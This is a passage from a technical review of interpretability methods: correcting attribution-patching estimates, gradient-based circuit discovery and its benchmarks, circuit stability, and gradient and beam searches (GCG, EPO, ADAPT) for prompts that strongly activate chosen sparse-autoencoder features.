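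Survey statisticians know this problem. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the average of many predictions using the average error on a small set of exact measurements. Their basic method assumes that both sets come from the same population. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show that a researcher can measure the cases likely to have the largest errors more often and still get an unbiased average. To do this, the researcher weights each error by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an error with a one-in-four chance counts four times. This weighting can't correct a shift based only on the largest estimates, because the other components had no chance of selection.

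The sample has a price, since it uses up measurements that could have replaced large estimates with exact values. Compared with measuring only the largest estimates,

error saved = benefit of the best possible shift − loss from estimating that shift − error the displaced measurements would have removed

In Gemma, shifting by the sample's median gave 96% to 97% of the benefit of the best shift. The loss from the displaced measurements was only about 1.4 percentage points on one task where the overall saving was 20%.

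A small sample is enough because the median depends on the order of the errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang show that the median of 64 sampled errors has at least a 98% chance of lying between the 30th and 70th percentiles of all the errors in the layer, whether the layer has a thousand neurons or a million. In practice, 32 measurements worked about as well as 64, and 128 brought no consistent gain.

### Results on models with 9 to 32 billion parameters

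The table gives the reduction in average error compared with spending the same time measuring the largest estimates. "Names" and "facts" are the same kinds of task as in the previous section, and "agreement" means choosing the verb form that matches the subject.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Names | Facts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
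| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The result for names on the largest model rests on only ten prompts. More importantly, the errors were small even before correction. In a comparison on Gemma, they totaled 1.4% to 1.8% of the total effect. Measuring the largest estimates exactly left errors of 0.9% to 1.7%, and Guided-AP left 0.7% to 1.2%.

Whether this saves time depends on the accuracy needed. To bring the error on names below 1% in Gemma, Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer, while exactly measuring the neurons with the largest estimates took 16.4 seconds and 2,416 measurements. On agreement, measuring the 32 neurons with the largest estimates reached the same target in 0.4 seconds, while Guided-AP took 1.3 seconds. On facts, Guided-AP missed the target, stopping at an error of 1.2%. The five-step curvature correction from the previous section was the slowest option, taking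 about 170 seconds per layer for 256 neurons, which is longer than patching every neuron directly.

Some of the shared error could come from rounding. Every measured effect is a patched output minus the same unpatched output, so a rounding error in the unpatched run would shift all the measured effects by the same amount. Zhang, Zheng and Wang recomputed the model's last step at higher precision and scored their original estimates against the new values. The reduction for names in Gemma fell from 17.4% to 10.1%, and for facts in Qwen3-32B from 17.5% to 8.2%. When they also used the more precise values in the sample, the reductions rose to 16.3% and 14.2%. Most of the shared error therefore doesn't come from rounding in that last step. But the earlier layers still ran at ordinary precision, so rounding there could still contribute.

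A shift also can't correct every kind of shared error. If all the estimates are twice as large as they should be, they need to be halved. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) fits a single scaling factor from a few direct measurements. In a small model, this raised R², a measure of fit that is 1 for perfect predictions, from 0.82 to 0.96 on interventions not used for the fitting. Erramilli argues that if a correction still fails on such interventions, more measurements won't help, because the errors have a pattern that the correction can't express. The robot-control models may be an example. For some altered instructions, Wulff and Cangelosi found that the estimates were fairly accurate in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones, so a single factor for all layers wouldn't have been enough.

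### Corrections learned from earlier prompts

Someone who studies a task over thousands of prompts can learn each component's typical error once and reuse it. Zhang, Zheng and Wang tested this on the attention heads of two models. They made 1,600 direct measurements spread over 50 prompts, favouring the heads with the largest estimates. Next, they estimated every head's average effect over 100 new prompts. They corrected each estimate by adding the head's average error from the earlier measurements, without patching anything on the new prompts. The table shows how this changed the error in the average effects.

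| Model | Names | Facts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +5% | −75% | −19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +52% | −79% | −25% |

The estimates on facts improved even though the exact measurements covered only 13% of the heads in one model and 18% in the other. The remaining heads kept their original estimates, so a few heads must have caused most of the error. The apparent gains on agreement could be due to chance.

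Averaging the 1,600 measured effects without the estimates gave 6 to 15 times as much error as using the measurements to correct the estimates. The analysis by Angelopoulos and colleagues suggests why. If the estimates capture most of the variation between prompts, their errors vary much less than the effects do, so a few measurements are enough to estimate the average error accurately.

On names, the correction made Qwen2.5-7B's average effects 52% less accurate. The likely cause is again a biased sample, this time of prompts. Suppose a head's exact effect is 2 above its estimate on the one prompt in ten where the estimate is large, and 0.5 below it on all the others. The average estimate is then 0.25 too high, but a researcher who measures the head only when its estimate is large will add 2 to it, making the error nine times as large. A correction helps only if it moves the average estimate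 in the right direction and by less than twice the average error.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang describe the failure as consistent with this kind of bias but haven't shown that the bias caused it. An alternative calibration gives that explanation some support. It used random probes of the model's curvature, which cover every head, and lowered the error on the same model and task by about 8%. On facts, it did less well than the calibration from exact measurements, reducing the error by 46% on both models, probably because curvature at the start of a step describes only part of the error.

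### The size of an error and its sign

Recorded errors can also guide the choice of heads to patch on each new prompt. This choice depends on the expected size of each head's error, while correcting an estimate without patching also requires the error's sign. Suppose one head's error alternates between +1 and −1, while another's is always +0.3. Patching the first head removes more error, but a fixed correction can't improve its estimate because its average error is zero. Adding 0.3 to the second head's estimate makes it exact. Zrnic and Candès train their model of numerical errors to predict only the size, because they use it only to decide what to measure.

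The two uses succeeded on different tasks. For names in Qwen3-8B, patching the 16 heads with the largest predicted errors left 12% less error than using the same total compute to patch the heads with the largest estimates, although the fixed correction slightly worsened the averages. For facts, the fixed correction removed three-quarters of the error in the averages, but choosing 16 heads by predicted error left 20% more error on individual prompts. The heads with the largest estimates already included those with the largest errors, so learning to predict the errors could add little. For names in Qwen2.5-7B, choosing heads by predicted error was 29% worse with 16 measurements per prompt and 12% better with 128. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports a similar risk in surveys, where choosing cases by poor predictions of error can produce very noisy estimates.

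These comparisons spread the calibration time over a projected 10,000 prompts. With 100 prompts, measuring the largest estimates was always the better choice, and with 1,000, no learned choice was reliably better. Where a learned choice did save time with 16 measurements per prompt, it took between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts to make up for calibration. The fixed correction took only about 500 to 2,700. Much of this is due to fixed overhead. On one task the 1,600 measurements took 14 seconds, while full calibration, including loading the model, took from 384 to 1,050 seconds. A researcher who already has the model running would probably need fewer prompts.

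None of this reliably improved the list of the ten largest effects. On single prompts, Guided-AP and the baseline both found nearly all of them. Across prompts, the learned choices usually made no detectable difference, and in some settings for names the share they found was 3 to 7 percentage points lower. In one setting, using the curvature probes cut error by 11% but lowered the share of the top ten found from 99.2% to 97.0%. Nanda argues that in exploratory work, missing an important component matters far more than misjudging the size of its effect. For such work, patching the components with the largest estimates is still the sensible way to use the exact measurements. Guided-AP is better suited to someone who needs accurate sizes for thousands of separate effects, though even exact sizes aren't enough to predict what happens when several components change together.

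## Circuits built from gradient scores

Patching components one at a time measures what each does alone. It doesn't test whether a circuit, a small set of components and connections, can produce the behaviour with the rest of the model switched off. Gradients can score every connection in a model within seconds, but more accurate scores for single parts don't always give a better circuit. For example, one of the best methods on the main benchmark deliberately alters the gradient, and it did worse than plain attribution patching in tests on single attention heads. The circuits also change considerably with the examples and settings used to find them.

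### From scores to a circuit

A component's input is a sum of earlier components' outputs. A researcher can therefore replace what one component passes to another while leaving what it passes to everything else unchanged. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 such connections in the usual breakdown, and patching them directly takes a forward pass for each. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. For a connection from component i to component j,

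score = (output of i on the original prompt − output of i on the altered prompt) · gradient at the input of j

Edge attribution patching (EAP) needs the same three passes as attribution patching. Zhang and Wang report that EAP took 1.6 seconds for GPT-2 Small with 100 examples. A positive score means the connection should help the model give the right answer.

The researcher keeps the connections with the highest scores and switches off the others by feeding them activations from the altered prompt. *Faithfulness* measures how much of the behaviour survives:

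faithfulness = (circuit − everything off) / (full model − everything off)

Each term is usually the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. If this margin is 4 for the full model, −1 with everything switched off and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8. Faithfulness can exceed 1, because some connections shift the margin towards the wrong answer and switching them off widens it.

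### Exact scores and a poor circuit

Suppose paths A and B carry the same information, a weak path C carries something else, and

output = A + B − A · B + C

With A and B at 1 and C at 0.2, the output is 1.2. Setting a path to 0 switches it off.

| Path | Drop when only this path is off | Output when only this path is on |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Switching off either A or B alone changes nothing, because the other is enough. A researcher who could keep only one path would choose C, which has the largest measured effect, and get a faithfulness of 0.17, whereas keeping A would have given 0.83. The gradient for A is 1 − B, which is 0, so it also misses A's importance. Correcting the estimate for curvature wouldn't help, because it already matches the measured effect of switching off A, which is zero.

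### Averaging the gradient along the path

*EAP-IG*, which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines EAP with integrated gradients by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

The tanh step from 3 to 0 shows why this helps with saturation. An estimate from the starting slope alone misses almost all of the change. The slopes at the midpoints of the step's four quarters are 0.02, 0.09, 0.35 and 0.87. Their average, 0.33, gives an estimate of −0.995, which matches the real change to three decimal places.

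EAP-IG also helps with backups, for a different reason. Zhang and Wang note that integrated gradients can move components one at a time or all together. Moving one at a time recovers each component's own effect, but with ten points per head, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. EAP-IG moves all components together and needs only ten. In the example above, A and B then fall from 1 to 0 in step. The rate for A is 1 − B, so it rises from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. A and B each score 0.5 against 0.2 for C, so the researcher keeps the right path. However, 0.5 is the wrong estimate for removing A alone, which has an effect of 0.

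*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) distinguishes two versions of EAP-IG. EAP-IG-inputs blends the two prompts' inputs and runs the model on each blend, while EAP-IG-activations blends the internal activations directly.

### Attention that repairs itself

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows that backups also arise inside a single attention head. Suppose two tokens carry the same information and each gets an attention weight of 0.49, while a third carries none of it and gets 0.02. The head passes on 0.98 of the information. Removing the first token's attention score makes softmax shift nearly all of that token's weight to the second, so the total falls only to 0.96. Removing both scores reduces the total to 0.

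The gradient is small for the same reason. If s is a token's attention weight and g is the rate at which the output changes with that weight, then the rate for the attention score of token j is

sⱼ · Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where the sum runs over the other tokens. Tokens with the same information have the same g, so they cancel. Here g is 1 for the first two tokens and 0 for the third, which leaves 0.49 · 0.02 = 0.0098. In the saturated heads described earlier, patching revealed effects that the gradient missed. Here removing one score at a time misses them too.

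Edin and colleagues' method, *Gradient Interaction Modifications* (GIM), changes the backward pass in three places. For attention, it halves the scores before recomputing softmax, which evens out the weights. In the example, the weights become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the formula then gives 0.042, roughly four times its earlier value. Edin and colleagues chose this rule by experiment rather than deriving it. Its estimates came closer than the ordinary gradient's to the effect of removing a head's two largest attention scores together. They found self-repair in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset.

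GIM also treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as fixed, so that the other components' contributions don't grow to compensate for a missing one. Its last change halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For x · x at x = 3, the slope is 6, so the estimated effect of setting x to 0 is −18. The real effect is −9, which is what the halved gradient gives. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is too coarse when a component affects mainly one of the two factors.

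### Relevance patching

Like attribution patching, *relevance patching* (RelP) estimates the effect of patching one component, but it replaces the gradient with rates from an older technique for explaining network outputs. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule for each kind of layer, and many of the rules treat part of a calculation as constant.

GELU, a common activation function, multiplies its input x by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = −1 the gate is 0.159, so the output is −0.159. The slope there is −0.083, so the gradient predicts that raising x to 0 will lower the output, but the output actually rises by 0.159. RelP holds the gate fixed and uses 0.159 as the rate, which gives the exact change because the step ends at zero. For a step from −1 to 1, the output rises by 1.00, while RelP estimates a rise of 0.32 and the gradient estimates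 a fall of 0.17.

Patching usually replaces an activation with its value from another prompt rather than with zero, so only experiments can show whether the rules help. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of John-and-Mary prompts in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where attribution patching is weakest. RelP takes no more passes than attribution patching. In Pythia-70M, it also found circuits of sparse autoencoder features for subject–verb agreement that were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients.

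One of the rules freezes the attention weights. Some heads in the John-and-Mary circuit work by changing where later heads attend, and this rule leaves that effect out of their scores. Edin and colleagues keep the gradient through attention in GIM because discarding it may lose crucial information.

### Results on the benchmark

Mueller and colleagues' 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests circuits on the John-and-Mary task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. For each method, it builds circuits that keep from 0.1% to 100% of the connections and plots faithfulness against size. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under this curve, so higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. Edin and colleagues report both measures across 11 combinations of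 model and task, with models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM scores far higher than the other methods on CPR, but its average faithfulness of 2.13 means that its circuits typically produce the behaviour at more than twice its strength in the full model. A method can therefore raise its CPR by leaving out connections that favour the wrong answer. CMD penalises this exaggeration, and plain EAP does almost as well as GIM on it.

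The two measures also rank connections differently when building circuits. CPR uses the signed score, so a connection with a large negative score goes in last, while CMD ignores the sign, so the same connection goes in early. Edin and colleagues consider CMD flawed because it penalises methods for correctly identifying harmful connections. They suggest that GIM may lead in CPR because it distinguishes helpful connections from harmful ones, which fits the results in both columns. Someone who wants to know how the model behaves, including its mistakes, should probably give CMD more weight.

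Both areas depend mostly on large circuits, because sizes above a fifth of all connections make up 80% of the horizontal axis. They therefore provide little information about the very small circuits that researchers hope to study by hand.

Zhang and Wang later reported results for the five-step curvature correction, applied to connections instead of heads. The table combines their CPR figures with Edin and colleagues' figures for exact patching and GIM. Published results for exact patching cover only three combinations.

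| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | Five corrected steps | Exact patching | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 2.30 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.85 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 | – | 3.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 | – | 2.52 |
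| Gemma-2-2B, easy science | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 | – | 2.36 |

Small gaps between the two papers' figures mean little, because the papers report different scores for the same method on the same task. For EAP on the easy science questions, Edin and colleagues report 1.08 and the other paper reports 1.43.

On GPT-2, exact patching gave the best circuits. On Qwen, it gave worse circuits than EAP-IG-inputs, which only approximates the effects. On the names task, exact patching had a CMD of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs. If Qwen has more backups, they could explain this in the same way as in the example with paths A and B. But the corrected steps are meant to estimate the same single-connection effects as exact patching, and they gave better circuits on Qwen. If both methods had measured those effects accurately, their circuits would have been nearly the same, so part of the poor result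 may come from how exact patching was run in the benchmark.

### Better circuits, worse scores for single heads

Zhang and Wang also tested how well GIM estimates the effect of replacing one head, which is what attribution patching is meant to estimate. GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the names task in GPT-2, the error on the five most important heads was 55% with GIM and 18% with attribution patching. On the facts task in Gemma-2-9B, it was 90% with GIM and 61% with attribution patching. The exception was the years task in GPT-2, where GIM reduced the error from 44% to 41%. GIM was also usually worse at identifying the top five heads. On the facts task in Llama-3.1-8B, it found 24% of them, compared with 46% for attribution patching.

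The results are compatible because GIM estimates what would happen if parts that back each other up changed together. That estimate is too high when only one of them changes. Researchers should use attribution patching to predict whether disabling a particular head will change the output. GIM or EAP-IG is more useful for finding parts that can together produce the behaviour.

The size of the gap is less certain, because Zhang and Wang may not have tested the full GIM method. They mention only one of its three changes, the one to softmax. On the related task of scoring input tokens, Edin and colleagues found that adding just one of the changes to an ordinary gradient gave small and inconsistent gains, while combining all three worked much better. In a separate comparison on Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang's version lowered the median error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, so the damage seems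 concentrated in the most important heads.

### How much circuits vary

Researchers usually publish one circuit for each behaviour, found with one set of prompts and one choice of settings. Méloux and colleagues treated the circuit as a statistical estimate and measured how much it varies.

Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When every connection in GPT-2 Small was patched exactly on each prompt, a connection's effect often had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With scores from edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but choosing a circuit requires a cut-off, and a small change in the average can move a borderline connection across it.

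They then drew 100 new datasets by sampling with replacement from the original prompts, and ran EAP-IG on each. They measured overlap with the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 across GPT-2 Small, two versions of Llama-3.2-1B and three tasks. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Circuits from freshly generated or paraphrased prompts overlapped more, at about 0.8, though one of the three tasks had no paraphrases. The Llama circuits varied more than the GPT-2 ones.

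Changing the settings could replace most of the circuit. The table shows four of the seven configurations compared on the years task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The reference is the most typical of the seven circuits, and a circuit's error is the share of prompts on which it disagrees with the full model.

| Configuration | Connections | Overlap with the reference | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs, mean activations (reference) | 28 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
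| EAP-IG-inputs | 16 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| EAP | 23 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 17 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The last circuit shares only 4 connections with the reference but reproduces the model's answers about as well. Either the model has several routes to the answer, like paths A and B, or the test is so easy that bad explanations also pass. The results for the John-and-Mary task are harder to interpret because the circuits, which had between 3 and 12 connections, disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. That comparison therefore shows how much poor circuits vary.

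Méloux and colleagues recommend publishing the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest treating a circuit as stable if that average exceeds 0.8. Their index counts every connection equally, so a circuit whose important connections stay the same while its minor ones change would score low. They did not test GIM, but any method that averages noisy scores and applies a cut-off faces the same problem.

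### Guaranteeing that a circuit is stable

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) build circuits by voting across many runs of a circuit-finding method such as EAP-IG. Before each run, they delete each example from the full dataset with probability p. A connection goes into the circuit if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the runs, and is ruled out if it is absent from more than that fraction. Otherwise the method abstains, and the connection is left out.

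This gives a guarantee about other datasets. If someone adds, deletes or replaces r examples, the edit can affect a run only if at least one of those examples survives the deletions. The chance of that is at most 1 − pʳ, so a connection's share of the votes can't move by more than this amount. A connection with a share above τ therefore keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half, which gives

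r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, r is 4. Deleting only half the examples each time lowers r to 0, so a useful guarantee requires finding circuits from small fractions of the data. The guarantee holds at a stated confidence level, because the vote shares are estimated from a limited number of runs.

With EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits used up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones at the same or higher accuracy. Many of the connections that vary between datasets seem unnecessary.

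However, four edits is a small change. Resampling 100 prompts with replacement leaves out about 37 of them on average, so the guarantee doesn't cover the variation that Méloux and colleagues measured. It also doesn't show that the circuit is correct, only that it is stable. If the base method misses the same backup path in every run, the vote will certify that the path isn't part of the circuit.

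### Exact gradients for a substitute model

*Attribution graphs*, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, avoid the approximation error by changing the model. The method replaces the MLP layers with a network of sparse, more readable features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. For each prompt, it freezes the attention weights and the scaling factors in layer normalisation at the values the original model computed. The path from one feature to the next then involves only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so the gradient times a feature's activation is exactly what that feature contributes to the next one's input, however large the contribution is.

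The substitute model matches the original on the prompt that the graph describes, because an added error term makes up for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The two models can still respond differently to a change. For example, an attention head might give a weight of 0.5 to each of two tokens that carry the same information. With the weights frozen, each token contributes half the output. In the original model, removing the first token's attention score shifts its weight to the second, and the output stays the same. Freezing the weights also leaves unexplained why the head attended to those tokens.

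Curvature may be a minor problem when patching individual features. Zhang and Wang patched about 2,500 sparse autoencoder features at each of two layers of GPT-2 Small, without replacing the rest of the model. Attribution patching estimates correlated with the measured effects at above 0.999 in both layers, probably because changing one feature is a very small step. For attribution graphs, the more important check is to change a group of features in the original model and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

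## Searching for prompts that activate a chosen feature

A prompt search looks for text that maximizes a chosen number in a language model, such as the activation of a neuron or sparse autoencoder feature, or the score of a particular next word. Researchers use these searches to learn what a feature responds to and what triggers a behaviour. Replacing a token is a much larger change than patching a single feature, so first-order estimates of the effect are often wrong. The standard search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), therefore uses gradients only to choose which replacements to try. GCG finds strongly activating prompts for many features, but its results depend heavily on chance. A method that combines it with a gradient-free search does better.

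The usual alternative is to run a large collection of text through the model and save the passages that activate each feature most. One run covers thousands of features, but it can only find what the collection contains. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) adapted GCG to search for prompts directly. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar studied a neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to "i.e." and "for example", and found that it responds even more strongly to "i.e. for example". It also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", which is rare in ordinary text. But a prompt search has to start again for every feature.

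### Jumping from one token to another

A model converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that it passes to the first layer. Each token in the vocabulary has one fixed embedding, so the first-order estimate for a swap has to cover the whole distance between the two tokens' embeddings, which may be large.

Suppose only one number in the embedding matters. It is 0 for the current token, and changing it to x changes the feature's activation by x − x³/4. The slope at 0 is 1, so the estimated change is x.

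| Replacement token | Value of x | Estimated change | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.198 |
| B | 3 | 3 | −3.75 |
| C | −3 | −3 | 3.75 |

The estimate is accurate for A, the nearby token, but it ranks the worst replacement first and the best one last.

One way to avoid the long jump is to adjust the embedding in small steps, recomputing the gradient each time, and then switch to the nearest real token. The small steps keep the gradient accurate, but the final switch is another jump, which Thompson and colleagues note can leave the feature with a low activation. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that a model fails to process properly, considers only replacements close to the current token, where the estimate is most accurate. In the example, this approach would find A but not C.

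### A shortlist, then a measurement

HotFlip, the method that introduced the estimate for token swaps, relies on it to choose each change. When a text needs several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues keep a small set of partly altered versions and recompute the gradient for each one after every change. Later methods add a direct check. According to Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, picks one position in the prompt and tests several replacements there. Their own method, GCG, considers every position at once. Each round has four steps:

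1. A forward and a backward pass give an estimate for every possible swap.
2. GCG shortlists the k tokens with the best estimates at each position.
3. It draws a random sample of the shortlisted swaps and runs the model on each altered prompt.
4. It keeps the altered prompt with the best measured result.

GCG did much better than AutoPrompt with the same number of test runs per round. Most of the computation goes into the test runs, so the shortlist has to be good enough to make them worthwhile.

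A ten-token prompt has about 2.6 million possible single-token swaps if the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, as Gemma 2's does. Shortlisting 512 tokens per position leaves 5,120 swaps, of which a typical round might test 32.

As with attribution patching, testing only the candidates with the highest estimates catches overestimates but not underestimates. In the example above, a shortlist of two would contain B and A, so GCG would test both, reject B and accept A, without ever testing C.

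### Features with known examples

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested prompt searches on 486 sparse autoencoder features, 81 from each of six layers of Gemma 2 2B. They chose features that vary in how often they are active, how many different tokens activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or longer passages.

The website Neuronpedia lists the passages from a text collection that activate each feature most. Cardoso and colleagues divided the feature's activation on each search's best prompt by its activation on the top passage. A ratio above 1 means that the search found a prompt that activates the feature more than any listed passage, while a ratio well below 1 shows that the search failed, because a better input exists.

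They compared four methods:

- GCG improved six prompts of ten tokens independently for 50 rounds, and the best one counted.
- *Beam search* used no gradients. It built prompts one token at a time, sampling likely next tokens from the model's own predictions and keeping the 128 most strongly activating prompts at each step.
- *Evolutionary prompt optimisation* (EPO), the method that Thompson and colleagues developed from GCG, also rewarded *fluency*, meaning text that the model itself finds probable.
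- ADAPT, their own method, started with several separate beam searches. It then improved the resulting prompts, using GCG's swaps half the time and tokens sampled from the model's predictions the other half.

The table gives the share of features for which one method reached a higher activation than another.

| Comparison | Share of features |
|---|---|
| GCG over beam search | 56.4% |
| GCG over EPO | 63.2% |
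| Beam search over EPO | 50.2% |
| ADAPT over GCG | 70.4% |
| ADAPT over EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT over beam search | 84.0% |

GCG's lead over beam search is small but probably not due to chance. It won on about 274 of the 486 features, and if the two methods were equally likely to win, it would usually win on between 221 and 265. Going by the published settings, beam search tested about 41,000 candidate prompts per feature, while GCG tested at most 9,600. Gradients therefore seem to make each test more productive, although GCG also spends time on backward passes.

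The average combines layers in which the methods performed differently. GCG was the best of the three older methods in the early layers, but its results got worse with depth, and beam search did slightly better in the last layers. One possible reason is that more computation separates the tokens from a late feature, so the effect of swapping a token can be less linear. Cardoso and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

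GCG and beam search also tended to fail on different features, which would explain why combining them worked so well. ADAPT's results were more even across the layers, and GCG succeeded on few features where ADAPT failed. However, ADAPT differs from GCG in several ways, including keeping groups of prompts separate so that one early success can't displace all the others. The comparison doesn't show how much each part contributes.

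### How much the gradient ranking is worth

Cardoso and colleagues then examined the shortlist by trying new swaps on the prompts recorded during GCG's best and worst searches for 50 features. They noted which swaps raised the activation and their positions in the gradient-based ranking.

They first drew swaps from a shortlist of the top 1,024 tokens. The successful swaps were spread almost evenly over the ranks, so a token near the top of the list was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom. The top ranks still accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement, because their gains were larger on average. When they instead drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, better-ranked tokens improved the prompt more often.

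These results are compatible because the shortlist covers only the top 0.4% of the vocabulary. Suppose the chance that a swap helps falls steadily from 10% for the best-ranked token to 1% for the worst. Across the 1,024 shortlisted tokens, it would fall only from 10% to 9.96%, a difference too small for an experiment of this size to detect. The gradient can therefore help exclude most of the vocabulary even if it does little to rank the tokens that remain.

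GCG samples from its shortlist at random. Ignoring the shortlist's order loses little, because the order contains so little information. The largest gains do cluster at the top, so sampling the top ranks more often might still speed up the search, at the risk of trying similar tokens repeatedly.

Cardoso and colleagues also looked for good swaps that the gradient misses. They sampled replacements from the model's own predictions and checked where the gradient ranked the successful ones. Many ranked near the top, but a second cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, ranked near the very bottom. GCG would never have tried these tokens, just as it would never have tried token C. They conclude that the gradient systematically undervalues such tokens. That may be right, but the model predicts punctuation often, so part of the cluster could reflect how many punctuation tokens they tried.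 Comparing the share of tried tokens that helped at each rank would settle the question.

### Identical starts, different prompts

GCG samples randomly, so two searches from the same prompt can proceed differently. To measure this, Cardoso and colleagues took 50 features from the last three layers, mostly ones that had been difficult to activate with GCG. For each feature, they ran GCG three times from a prompt that the model had written and three times from a prompt of random tokens.

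The final activations of runs with identical starts typically spanned a range of 0.20, as a fraction of the activation on the best known passage. If that passage activates a feature at 50, one run might end at 30 and another at 40. The starting point also mattered, since the model-written prompt led to a higher activation in 62% of comparisons. But there was only one prompt of each kind, chosen because they had given the best and worst average results in the main experiment, so the advantage may come from that particular text rather than from model-written text in general.

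Both effects occur because a search can reach a prompt that no single swap improves, even though a much better prompt exists. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) point out in *ContextBench* that improving such a prompt may require changing several tokens together. Two of their remedies let the search make larger changes. In one, GPT-4o periodically proposes new prompts based on the current ones. In the other, a second language model rewrites the tokens that contribute least to the activation. Both versions beat standard EPO on most of the features tested.

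Thompson and colleagues saw an even wider spread on the "example" neuron. Over 60 EPO runs from different random prompts, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Nearly all the prompts they found with activations above 5 contained phrases related to examples, but many unrelated prompts reached activations up to 5. Someone whose only run stopped at 2.4 could easily have misunderstood what the neuron does.

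To reduce this risk, EPO restarts every 30 rounds, discarding all but one of its prompts and building a new set from the one it keeps. Running the search several times independently also helps, and how much the results differ gives a rough idea of how reliable the search is for a given feature. But even if the runs agree, they may all have missed a better prompt.

### Strong activation and readable text

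GCG's prompts are usually gibberish that mixes languages, word fragments and punctuation. Cardoso and colleagues asked three raters, one of them an author, to judge how clearly the prompts for 60 features showed what each feature responds to. For GCG, the ratings correlated with activation strength at 0.645. Prompts that activated a feature more strongly than the best passage known for it were nearly always understandable, even when the search didn't reward fluency. ADAPT's prompts received significantly higher ratings than GCG's.

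Rewarding fluency didn't help in these experiments. Stronger rewards lowered the activations that GCG reached, and a moderate reward left the ratings about the same. Thompson et al. and Graham et al. have another reason to want fluent prompts. They want to find text that a model might plausibly receive in use.

Whether GCG or EPO does better can depend on how their prompts are scored. GCG beat EPO on 63% of features when Cardoso and colleagues compared activations alone. When Graham and colleagues counted only prompts that were about as predictable as human writing, EPO beat GCG on 92% of features, because most of GCG's prompts fell outside that range. GCG also had more independent attempts in the study by Cardoso and colleagues, since it could report the best of six independent prompts, while EPO's six tended to become slight variations of one another.

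### Asking a language model for the prompt

Graham and colleagues also compared gradient searches with GPT-4o, which had no access to the model's activations or gradients. They gave GPT-4o a description of each feature and the passages that activate the feature most, then asked it for a prompt that would activate the feature strongly. Across 205 features in Gemma and Llama models, GCG beat GPT-4o on 82% of features and EPO did so on 97%, again counting only reasonably fluent prompts. On only 17% of features did GPT-4o's prompt beat the best passage it had been shown.

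The feature descriptions were part of the problem. GPT-4o followed a misleading description of a feature that responded mostly to the digit "1". A gradient search starts from the feature's actual activation, so a bad description doesn't affect it.

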